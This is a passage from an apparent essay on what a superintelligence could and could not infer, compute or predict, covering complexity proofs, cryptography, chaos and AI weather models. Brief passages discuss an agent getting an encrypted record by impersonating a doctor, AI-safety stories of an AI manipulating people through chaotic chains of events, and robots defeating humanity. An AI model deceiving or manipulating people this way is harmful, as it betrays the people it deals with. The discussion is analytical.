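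The wider dispute over rapid self-improvement concerns how well thinking can replace chips, data and other inputs, as in Kording and Marinescu's model. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but adds that this could be wrong. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than inputs can replace each other in other industries. It concluded that there is a good chance chips would not slow the process until its late stages. By contrast, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates, according to a summary of the post, that the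 need for chips cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below the level at which progress would sustain itself. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the related problem that breakthroughs such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) pay off only at large scale, so small experiments may miss them. The most direct evidence comes from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year as much as they would earlier have risen in two, and credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence. The doubled pace shows that AI already helps considerably, but not that the loop will keep getting stronger with the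 same chips.

### How fast physical inputs could grow

In Kording and Marinescu's model, the ceiling on output is a multiple of P, so it rises as fast as physical production does. If robots could build more robots quickly, output would stop levelling off. A commenter on Kording's essay suggests that robots may lack intelligence more than hardware, in which case better AI would speed up physical production too. McGrew, who runs Arda, a factory automation company, similarly thinks that today's industrial robot arms are precise enough for 90% of factory tasks but lack the software. Engineers now take about half a year to build an automated line for a new part, and Arda wants to cut that to seven days.

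Physical growth can be far faster than anything in industry. In good conditions, the bacterium *E. coli* copies itself in about 20 minutes. A single cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but at that rate its descendants would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. They don't, because they run out of food within hours. So a machine made of ordinary matter can reproduce very quickly, but it soon uses up what it needs. Bacteria also have the advantage of being tiny and living on ready-made nutrients, whereas a robot factory needs mines, refineries and chip plants.

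The best-known estimates for industry are slower. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology, if AI did all the thinking. They suggested that very small machines might eventually do it in days or weeks, but called this speculative. Even one year would be demanding. InternetUA reports that a carmaker now spends two years and $200 million setting up a factory, and the new factory would then need time to produce the equipment for the next one. McGrew gives the example of bulldozers, which are needed both to clear the ground for data centers and to build the factory that makes bulldozers. A commenter on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* says that the bottleneck in manufacturing is usually tooling and supply chains rather than design.

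Small differences in doubling time lead to very different forecasts. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, thirty years at one every three years, and more than two centuries at the rate American capital has grown since 1987.

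## Finding what cannot be inferred or computed

An agent may be unable to answer a question because the data don't contain the answer, or because extracting it would take too much computation. When a medical record burns, the ash looks much the same whatever the record said. An encrypted record still contains all its information, and anyone could read it after trying enough keys. New measurements can supply missing data, while faster computers or a cleverer method can make a long computation practical.

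It is often hard to know in advance which obstacle stands in the way of answering a question. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence couldn't answer, argues that we usually learn that a problem has no shortcut only by looking for one and failing. It also sets aside questions such as "What should we do?", which no data or computation can settle until people agree on how to resolve their differences.

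### Why analysis cannot add information

Suppose X is the fact we want to know, such as which of two drugs is better, Y is the data, and Z is the conclusion somebody draws from the data. The conclusion depends on X only through the data, so

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If two possible worlds would have produced exactly the same data, any method of analysis gives the same conclusion in both. If they would have produced the data with slightly different probabilities, an analyst can use that difference but can't make it larger.

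Data here means everything the agent has to go on, including what it learned earlier. A radiologist gets more out of an X-ray than a layperson because years of training are data too. The inequality sets only an upper limit, and people often fall far short of it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. Together they implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. Anyone who read both sets could have found the idea, but testing it took an experiment.

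### How many patients a trial needs

A fact that takes one bit to record may give far less than one bit of information about the question being asked. Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one is equally likely to cure 50% or 55%. After seeing one patient on the new treatment, even a perfect reasoner will guess its cure rate correctly only 52.5% of the time. The patient's result gives roughly 0.002 bits of information about the true rate.

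A trial therefore needs many patients. A standard formula for the number in each of two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two cure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the treatments are equally good, the trial will wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For cure rates of 55% and 50%, this gives

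n = 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560 patients per group.

With groups of that size, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 1.8 percentage points, so the trial would usually detect a true difference of 5 points. With only 100 patients per group, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 7 points, and the trial would detect that same 5-point difference only about 11% of the time.

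A superintelligence given only these results would also need 1,560 patients per group, because the number of cures in each group contains all the information in the results about the cure rates.

Intelligence can, however, lead to a better trial. Suppose the 5-point average comes from a quarter of the patients, who gain 20 points, while the rest gain nothing. An agent that identified those patients from earlier research could run the trial on them alone. The trial would then compare 70% with 50%, which takes only about 90 patients per group. A new drug that helped every patient by 20 points would also need about 90 per group.

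A more informative measurement can reduce the number of patients needed by as much. If a blood test tracks the disease closely, and the treatment shifts the result by half a standard deviation, about 63 patients per group are enough. The agent could also use the patients' records to predict how each would do without the new treatment. If its predictions accounted for half of the variation in outcomes, adjusting for them would reduce the number of patients needed from 1,560 to about 780. These methods all use different data or more data, so they are consistent with the inequality.

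### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to what an agent can infer, but thinks it is far above anything people achieve. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars across the galaxy brighten or dim, timed so that people on Earth see one change each second, which delivers about four million bits in a month and a half. Scientists study the bits for the next ten years, and one of their two leading theories is that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture confirms this theory, a third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

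Much later, people realise that the senders are slow and not very bright, and that our universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computers. People study the senders' psychology, persuade them to give humanity internet access and trick one of them into mixing the chemicals for tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the people but only three days for the senders. The humans in the story represent a superintelligence, and the senders represent us.

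Yudkowsky concludes that not even Einstein came close to using sensory data efficiently. By his account, the theoretical limit is that each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits can therefore single out one possibility among about a million, and four million bits can single out one among 2^4,000,000. To reach this limit, an agent would use Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight and updates the weights with each new bit. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

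Most of the bits in a webcam frame have nothing to do with gravity, even though an uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about seven million of them, probably far more than it takes to write down the equations of general relativity. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal makes this the main objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Successive frames mostly repeat each other, so frame 2,001 adds very little to the first 2,000, and a better camera doesn't help if the relevant information never reaches it.

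Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their mutual pull would move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, apparently by mistake, but a webcam couldn't detect either.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple more than seven billion times as hard. To measure such a pull, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

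In the essay, titotal shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass and invites them to look for evidence of relativity. Near the end, readers learn that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Nobody could have deduced general relativity from them, because it played no part in producing them.

These objections refute the idea that an agent could come to know general relativity from a few frames. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, which is harder to rule out. One of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein's starting point for general relativity was that nobody inside could tell this acceleration from gravity. A commenter adds that Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same fall, so one could choose between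 them only by their simplicity. Still, a hypothesis is of little practical use when countless others also fit the data.

As titotal grants, a real AI would have far more than three frames. It could read every published experiment, which would put it in a position more like Swanson's. Yudkowsky's story is a good reason to expect that existing data hold many conclusions nobody has drawn yet, but it is weak evidence of how many, because he invented both the message and what people could learn from it.

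### Questions that no program can always answer

No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, because it would have to determine which programs eventually produce an answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

Suppose someone had written a tester that could determine whether any program would stop on a given input. They could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the tester outputs yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the tester outputs no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it stops only if the tester predicts that it won't, so the tester is wrong either way.

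Henry Rice later generalised the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a particular word. No program can answer such a question correctly for all programs, so no superintelligence could write a perfect detector of malicious software. But the theorem rules out only a detector that must give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs are correct, and a detector can return "don't know" for the programs it can't classify.

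A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and one could in principle wait to see which happens. But the wait could be impractically long, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Hardness that people believe and hardness they have proved

Many practical problems have methods that always work but take far too long. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved fast, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked fast. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities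 is NP-hard. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, and adding a 21st city multiplies that number by 20.

Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but by late November 2026 nobody had proved it. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, holds that the worst-case time needed to determine whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once (the satisfiability problem) grows exponentially with the number of variables. This conjecture had just turned out to be wrong. OpenAI announced the refutation on October 26, and Cook (2026) reported it the next day in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

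The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded by lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he reports raising it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the conjecture for calculations that use only addition and multiplication.

The refutation doesn't let anyone solve satisfiability problems faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input on which the algorithm does better.

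Proofs that a problem is hard are much rarer than fast methods, because they have to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Until 2026, for example, researchers couldn't prove that the number of logic gates needed to check whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved this in passing, in a paper about matrix multiplication. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed until two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, pointed it out.

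### The matrix multiplication limit

A matrix is a table of numbers, and most of the computation in today's AI models consists of multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

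On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Other researchers soon found proofs of their own, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote the method out explicitly. On November 24, OpenAI released another AI-generated proof, which shows that no method can have a lower exponent. For n = 10,000, the exponents compare as follows if we ignore constant factors:

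| Exponent | Status | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | schoolbook method | 1,000 billion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | best known in 2024 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, 2026, and the limit | 1 billion |
| 2 | what many expected | 0.1 billion |

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the proof of the limit. Suppose there were a method with an exponent below 9/4. It could be used to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. But a separate proof sets a minimum size for such networks, and the repeated shrinking would take them below it, so the method can't exist. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the site rebuilt the computer-checked version of the proof and that it passed two separate checkers.

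In 2024 the best known exponent for this task was 2.371, and the lowest possible was 2.25. AI reached 2.25 in October and proved in November that no method can go lower. This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to the model that found it. It also holds for matrices of every size, not only enormous ones, because the proof shows that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000.

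The proof covers exact multiplication of any two matrices by ordinary arithmetic, but not approximate answers, matrices that are mostly zeros or faster chips. Maier expects it to have no effect on practical computing, where the methods in use are still far from the limit.

### Guessing an encryption key

Encryption turns hard computation into protection. A 256-bit key is one of 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities. If a computer erased just one bit for each key it tried, Landauer's limit at room temperature would require

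2²⁵⁶ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun will emit about 10⁴⁴ joules in its life, so the search would use the lifetime output of almost three trillion Suns.

A reversible computer could avoid most of that energy use, so energy alone doesn't make the search impossible, but the number of keys would still be a problem. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at that rate per kilogram and trying one key per operation, would need about 60,000 years to try every key.

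A quantum computer could find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps with a method that Lov Grover published in 1996. Many popular accounts wrongly say that it could try all the keys at once. At a billion steps per second, the search would take about 10²² years, and a million such computers would make it only a thousand times faster. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method does substantially better if trying a key is the only way to learn anything about it.

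Larger quantum speed-ups depend on some structure in the problem. RSA, an older type of encryption still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem with structure that a large quantum computer could exploit. For problems without structure, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a new proof that rules out very large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about huge collections of random bits.

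These calculations matter only if the attacker has to guess, and nobody has proved that attackers must guess to break the ciphers in everyday use. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found long-standing weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

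No future discovery can break the cipher called the one-time pad, because the attacker lacks data rather than computing power. The cipher uses a secret, random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Every message of the right length then fits the encrypted text equally well, so the text carries no information about which one the sender wrote. Few people use one-time pads, because they must first get a long key to the other party in secret.

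### No computer can predict everything

Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* proves that no physical computer, even an infinitely fast one, can correctly predict every aspect of the future before it happens. The proof assumes that the universe could contain a second computer as powerful as the first, but it doesn't depend on chaos or quantum effects.

The core of the proof is a version of the liar paradox. Suppose we ask computer A, "Will B answer yes?" and ask computer B, "Will A answer no?" If A correctly answers yes, then B also answers yes, which is wrong because A did not answer no. If A correctly answers no, then B also answers no, which is wrong because A did answer no. So at least one of them must be wrong. The same reasoning rules out a device that can observe anything without error, and one that can bring about any result on demand.

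Wolpert's theorem shows that no machine inside the universe could be literally omniscient, including Laplace's intelligence if it were such a machine. The theorem doesn't establish how often the machine must be wrong. A computer could fail only on questions about other computers' answers, and predict everything else, without contradicting the theorem.

### Approximate answers and ways round a cipher

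Some people argue from theorems about computational complexity that AI will stay weak. Naam once argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence. The writer Gwern Branwen replies to such arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the theorems mostly concern methods that give an exact answer to every possible input, including the worst, and that real tasks seldom require this.

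Researchers have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. They knew this without knowing the shortest route because they had calculated a length that no route can beat. Gwern adds that an agent can often change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that their robots always know where they are. Naam's own example of a hard problem was protein folding, which AlphaFold now handles well without solving the underlying physics exactly.

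Gwern's point seems right, but it also limits what a superintelligence could gain. The perfect route through those 1.9 million cities would save it less than 0.05% of the distance. When a good approximation is available, a machine doesn't need to solve the hard, exact problem, but it also can't do much better than people with ordinary computers.

Some problems are hard even to approximate. Suppose we have a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and each condition is satisfied if at least one of three different variables has the value it specifies. Setting each variable by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once. An approximate answer can also be useless, as when half the digits of the key to a good cipher are wrong.

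An attacker, however, doesn't have to break the cipher. Gwern lists methods revealed by Edward Snowden's leak of documents from the NSA, the American electronic spying agency. The agency could intercept computers in the mail and plant bugs in them, tap the cables between data centers, or get keys through subpoenas and break-ins. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. He also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, if their rules of thumb were better than ours.

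*10 quick takes about AGI* (2023) goes further and overstates the case by claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. Online banking depends on attackers being unable to do certain computations in time, and an approximate answer wouldn't help a thief who has only the encrypted traffic.

### When a hardness proof settles a claim

A hardness proof settles a claim about a superintelligence if both are about the same task. We can therefore safely reject the claim that a superintelligence could detect every malicious program without error, multiply matrices with an exponent of 2.1, or read a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the encrypted text alone. The proofs against these claims don't rest on unproved conjectures, and they cover every method for the task as stated.

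Most arguments from hardness are less secure. Many depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, and such conjectures can be false, as the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. Others rely on how fast a problem's difficulty grows with input size, but the inputs people care about may be small enough to handle. Most questions about a particular drug, market or machine have no hardness proof. *The Structure of Opacity* notes that the lack of a known shortcut usually reflects the current state of knowledge and doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

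An agent may also be able to get what it wants without doing the hard task. For example, an agent that has only the hard drive can't read an encrypted medical record if the cipher has no flaw, but it would have a much better chance of getting the information if it could phone the hospital and pass for a doctor.

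## Testing for chaos, and whether control can replace prediction

Even an agent that knows the right laws and has plenty of computing power can fail to predict a chaotic system, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time. If δ(0) is the error in measuring the starting state, the error after time t is

δ(t) = δ(0) · exp(λt)

where λ (lambda), the Lyapunov exponent, sets how fast errors grow. The law holds only while the error is small, since a temperature forecast can't end up wrong by a million degrees. If a forecast is useful until the error reaches some size Δ, it stays useful for a time

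T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ / δ(0))

The length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so long forecasts need enormous precision. Suppose errors double every day. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely adds one day to the forecast, a thousand times as precisely adds ten days, and a million times as precisely adds twenty. For a car on a straight motorway, by contrast, a small error in the measured speed produces a position error that grows only in proportion to time, so measuring the speed a thousand times as precisely makes the forecast last a thousand times as long.

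### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a 2023 post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger analyzed a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, are arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The player launches a ball among the disks and wants it to keep bouncing between them for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path would pass the centre of the first disk at a distance b. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its direction changes by 2θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side, strikes at an angle that differs by

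dθ = db / (R cos θ)

which is at least db/R. The two balls therefore leave in directions that differ by 2dθ, and by the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk they are at least

(2L/R) · db = 5 db

apart. Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) has grown 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball would hit the next disk in the centre, the other would miss it.

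With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's path would become unpredictable after about three bounces. Making the launcher a million times as accurate, down to the size of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces. A further thousandfold gain would add about four more.

Heninger argues that nobody could do better than atomic precision even in principle, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exactly you fix an object's position, the less certain its velocity becomes. That seems wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the quantum minimum is around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom, though vibration and rough surfaces would limit precision long before that. But ten million times the precision would only raise the prediction limit from 12 bounces to about 22, so the overall argument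 still holds.

### Where the two-week limit on weather came from

Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who discovered chaos in a simple set of weather equations in 1963, usually gets credit for the idea that forecasts can't reach beyond two weeks. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces it instead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early simulation of the global atmosphere. At that rate, errors grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz's own estimate in 1969 was "perhaps three weeks", and he warned that it rested on assumptions he couldn't rigorously defend. Shen and colleagues conclude that the two-week limit is an empirical rule, like Moore's law, rather than fundamental physics.

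Lorenz did, however, give a reason to expect a firm limit, whatever its length. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to waves that circle the planet, and the small ones change fastest. An error in the small motions grows quickly and then spreads to larger ones. Suppose errors take five days to spread from ordinary storm systems to the largest weather patterns, 2.5 days to spread to storm systems from the next smaller size of motion, and so on, halving at each step. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., which never exceeds ten days however small the first error is. In the pinball game, more precision can always extend the prediction, if only by a few bounces. Here, λ rises as the error shrinks, so beyond some point more precision extends the forecast by almost nothing. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger kind of limit.

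Researchers later estimated the limit of weather forecasting by running physics-based simulations twice from almost identical starting states. Some of these estimates were about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes from about ten days to about 15.

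### Whether AI has moved the limit

Since 2022, AI models trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten physics-based ones. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a DeepMind model that makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the best conventional system of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures. That was a large improvement within the old limit, and it raised the question of whether such models could go past it.

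In the first test, reported in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran the AI model Pangu-Weather several times from very slightly different starting states. In a physics-based model, such differences grow very rapidly at first, especially around thunderstorms. In Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, as if better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely.

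In a larger follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig compared six AI models with a physics-based one, shrinking the starting uncertainty in stages to a thousandth of its present size. In the physics-based model, the forecast range grew steadily until the uncertainty was about a tenth of today's, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days. None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour for the right reasons. Some showed no limit. In others, errors did grow fast early on, but only because of numerical noise, which disappeared in two models when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor.

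In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that generate many possible forecasts instead of one. Uncertainty grew realistically in the large weather patterns, but the models failed to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. All three studies started their forecasts on the same day in June 2021, so they are less independent than they look.

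Either the AI models are missing something real, or the physics-based models exaggerate it. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argued for the second. For 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they had a computer adjust GraphCast's starting state until its forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as small as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases, adjusted over a longer period and with more decimal places, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept detectable skill for 33.

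The method needs to know the later weather to find the right starting state, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist. But adjusting millions of numbers after the event may compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes as well as correct the measurements. When they fed the adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

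Vonich and Hakim's next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the 30-day result look weaker still. In it, they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state, so a good fit is little evidence of whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they kept only the changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, GraphCast's error reduction fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

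*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the AI models are so accurate yet lack the butterfly effect because they learn from data that leave out small, fast motions. They learn the average influence of those motions without inheriting their rapid errors. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of that fall may come from the larger number of steps, since each adds its own error. But the paper reports the same pattern in a much simpler artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at every time step behaved more like the system itself, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about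 seven times worse than those of a network trained on only the slow ones at longer intervals.

So the limit on day-by-day forecasts has probably not moved. Within that limit, AI has made forecasts better and uses far less computing to produce them, but nobody has yet made a useful 30-day forecast without already knowing how the weather turned out. If the physics-based estimates are right, a superintelligence with much better instruments could extend today's ten-day forecasts by about five days, or perhaps by ten in the tropics.

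A superintelligence could also predict averages much further ahead than individual events. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. This doesn't always work, because in some systems the averages drift chaotically or depend on how the system started.

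### Chaos in brains

Heninger and Johnson also looked for chaos in the nervous system, and report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in sense organs can each behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. Nobody knows which kind of behaviour dominates in a whole brain. An atom-sized disturbance could alter a decision only if every level in between amplified it, and one of those levels may not be chaotic. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable for any agent. The evidence from neurons is consistent with this but falls well short of showing it.

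If they are right, some kinds of manipulation are impossible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events too complicated for humans to follow. To plan such a chain, the AI would have to predict how each person would react to a tiny change in the previous person's behaviour. Small errors would multiply from one person to the next, much as they do from one disk to the next.

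In ordinary persuasion, by contrast, a salesperson who gets an unexpected answer tries another approach. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post points out that people are already easy to manipulate, often by manipulators who aren't especially clever.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos could also make it much harder to copy a brain in software, since it may be that no simplified model of a chaotic neuron is good enough. Another commenter replies that a random number generator could stand in for the chaos, because chaos has no useful effects that anyone could predict. This seems right if the aim is to build a mind that works like a human one, but a random number generator wouldn't help anyone predict what a particular person will do.

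### Playing pinball without predicting it

Heninger concluded from the pinball calculation that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also described how professionals keep the ball away from the part of the board where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper, hold it still, and then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

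Gwern Branwen replied that this example refutes the conclusion. He says the best players can keep a ball in play for days, and that they stop because they are tired, not because of chaos. The limit of 12 bounces may be correct, but it doesn't affect their scores, and neither would a limit of 120. He adds that someone who cared only about the score could use a magnet or open the back of the machine.

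The reply is convincing for real pinball, because the player can act after the launch. Heninger's limit still applies to a game with the same physics in which the player launches the ball among the disks and may not touch it again.

### How speed replaces foresight

A feedback controller measures a system, corrects it, and then measures it again. If each correction leaves an error ε and the next one comes after a time τ, the error in between grows to no more than about

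ε · exp(λτ)

The formula doesn't include the length of the whole game. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce might put it back within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and the player would correct it again. This could keep the ball near the intended path indefinitely, with the same precision that gives only three bounces without corrections.

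The formula also shows why fast correction can make up for poor prediction. If errors double every second, a controller that acts ten times a second lets them grow by only 7% between corrections. It can use cheap sensors and a rough model, and it doesn't need a prediction of where the system would have been a minute later. It also needs only a small push, because it acts while the error is small.

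Gwern's example is nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma is turbulent, and without control it would escape within milliseconds. Sensors track its position and shape while a computer adjusts the magnets, typically thousands of times a second. The computer mostly has to work out which way the plasma is drifting and roughly how hard to push back, without predicting the swirls inside it. Even with this control, the plasma sometimes escapes.

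An upside-down pendulum shows that even measurement can be unnecessary. If you balance a 10-centimetre pendulum on its pivot, any tilt grows about 2.7-fold every tenth of a second. Placing it a million times as carefully would keep it up for only 1.4 seconds longer. But if the pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, the pendulum stands up by itself, because on average the shaking turns it towards the vertical more strongly than gravity turns it away. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained the effect in 1951. For small, fast vibrations the condition is

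a²ω² > 2gl

where a is how far the pivot moves each way, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the pendulum's length. If the pivot moves one centimetre each way, about 23 vibrations per second are enough. The motor has no sensor and no computer, and it does the same thing whatever the pendulum does.

### What control needs

Some commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post go further and describe chaotic systems as steerable. If tiny causes have large effects, an agent that understands the system can move it a long way with tiny pushes. This is true, but the agent has to keep pushing. One commenter notes that a chaotic system drifts from the agent's plan once the agent loses contact with it. Other agents can push too, and one with a faster feedback loop may be able to cancel the first agent's influence with much less intelligence than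 the first agent used to plan it.

Control also requires interventions that are strong and fast enough. Nobody can correct the atmosphere every hour, so the success of tokamaks gives little reason to expect that anyone could steer storms. Gwern answers that an agent can intervene at some other point. If it can't stop or divert a hurricane, it can change tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on the coast. This requires knowing how often hurricanes come, which is fairly predictable, but not when the next one will arrive.

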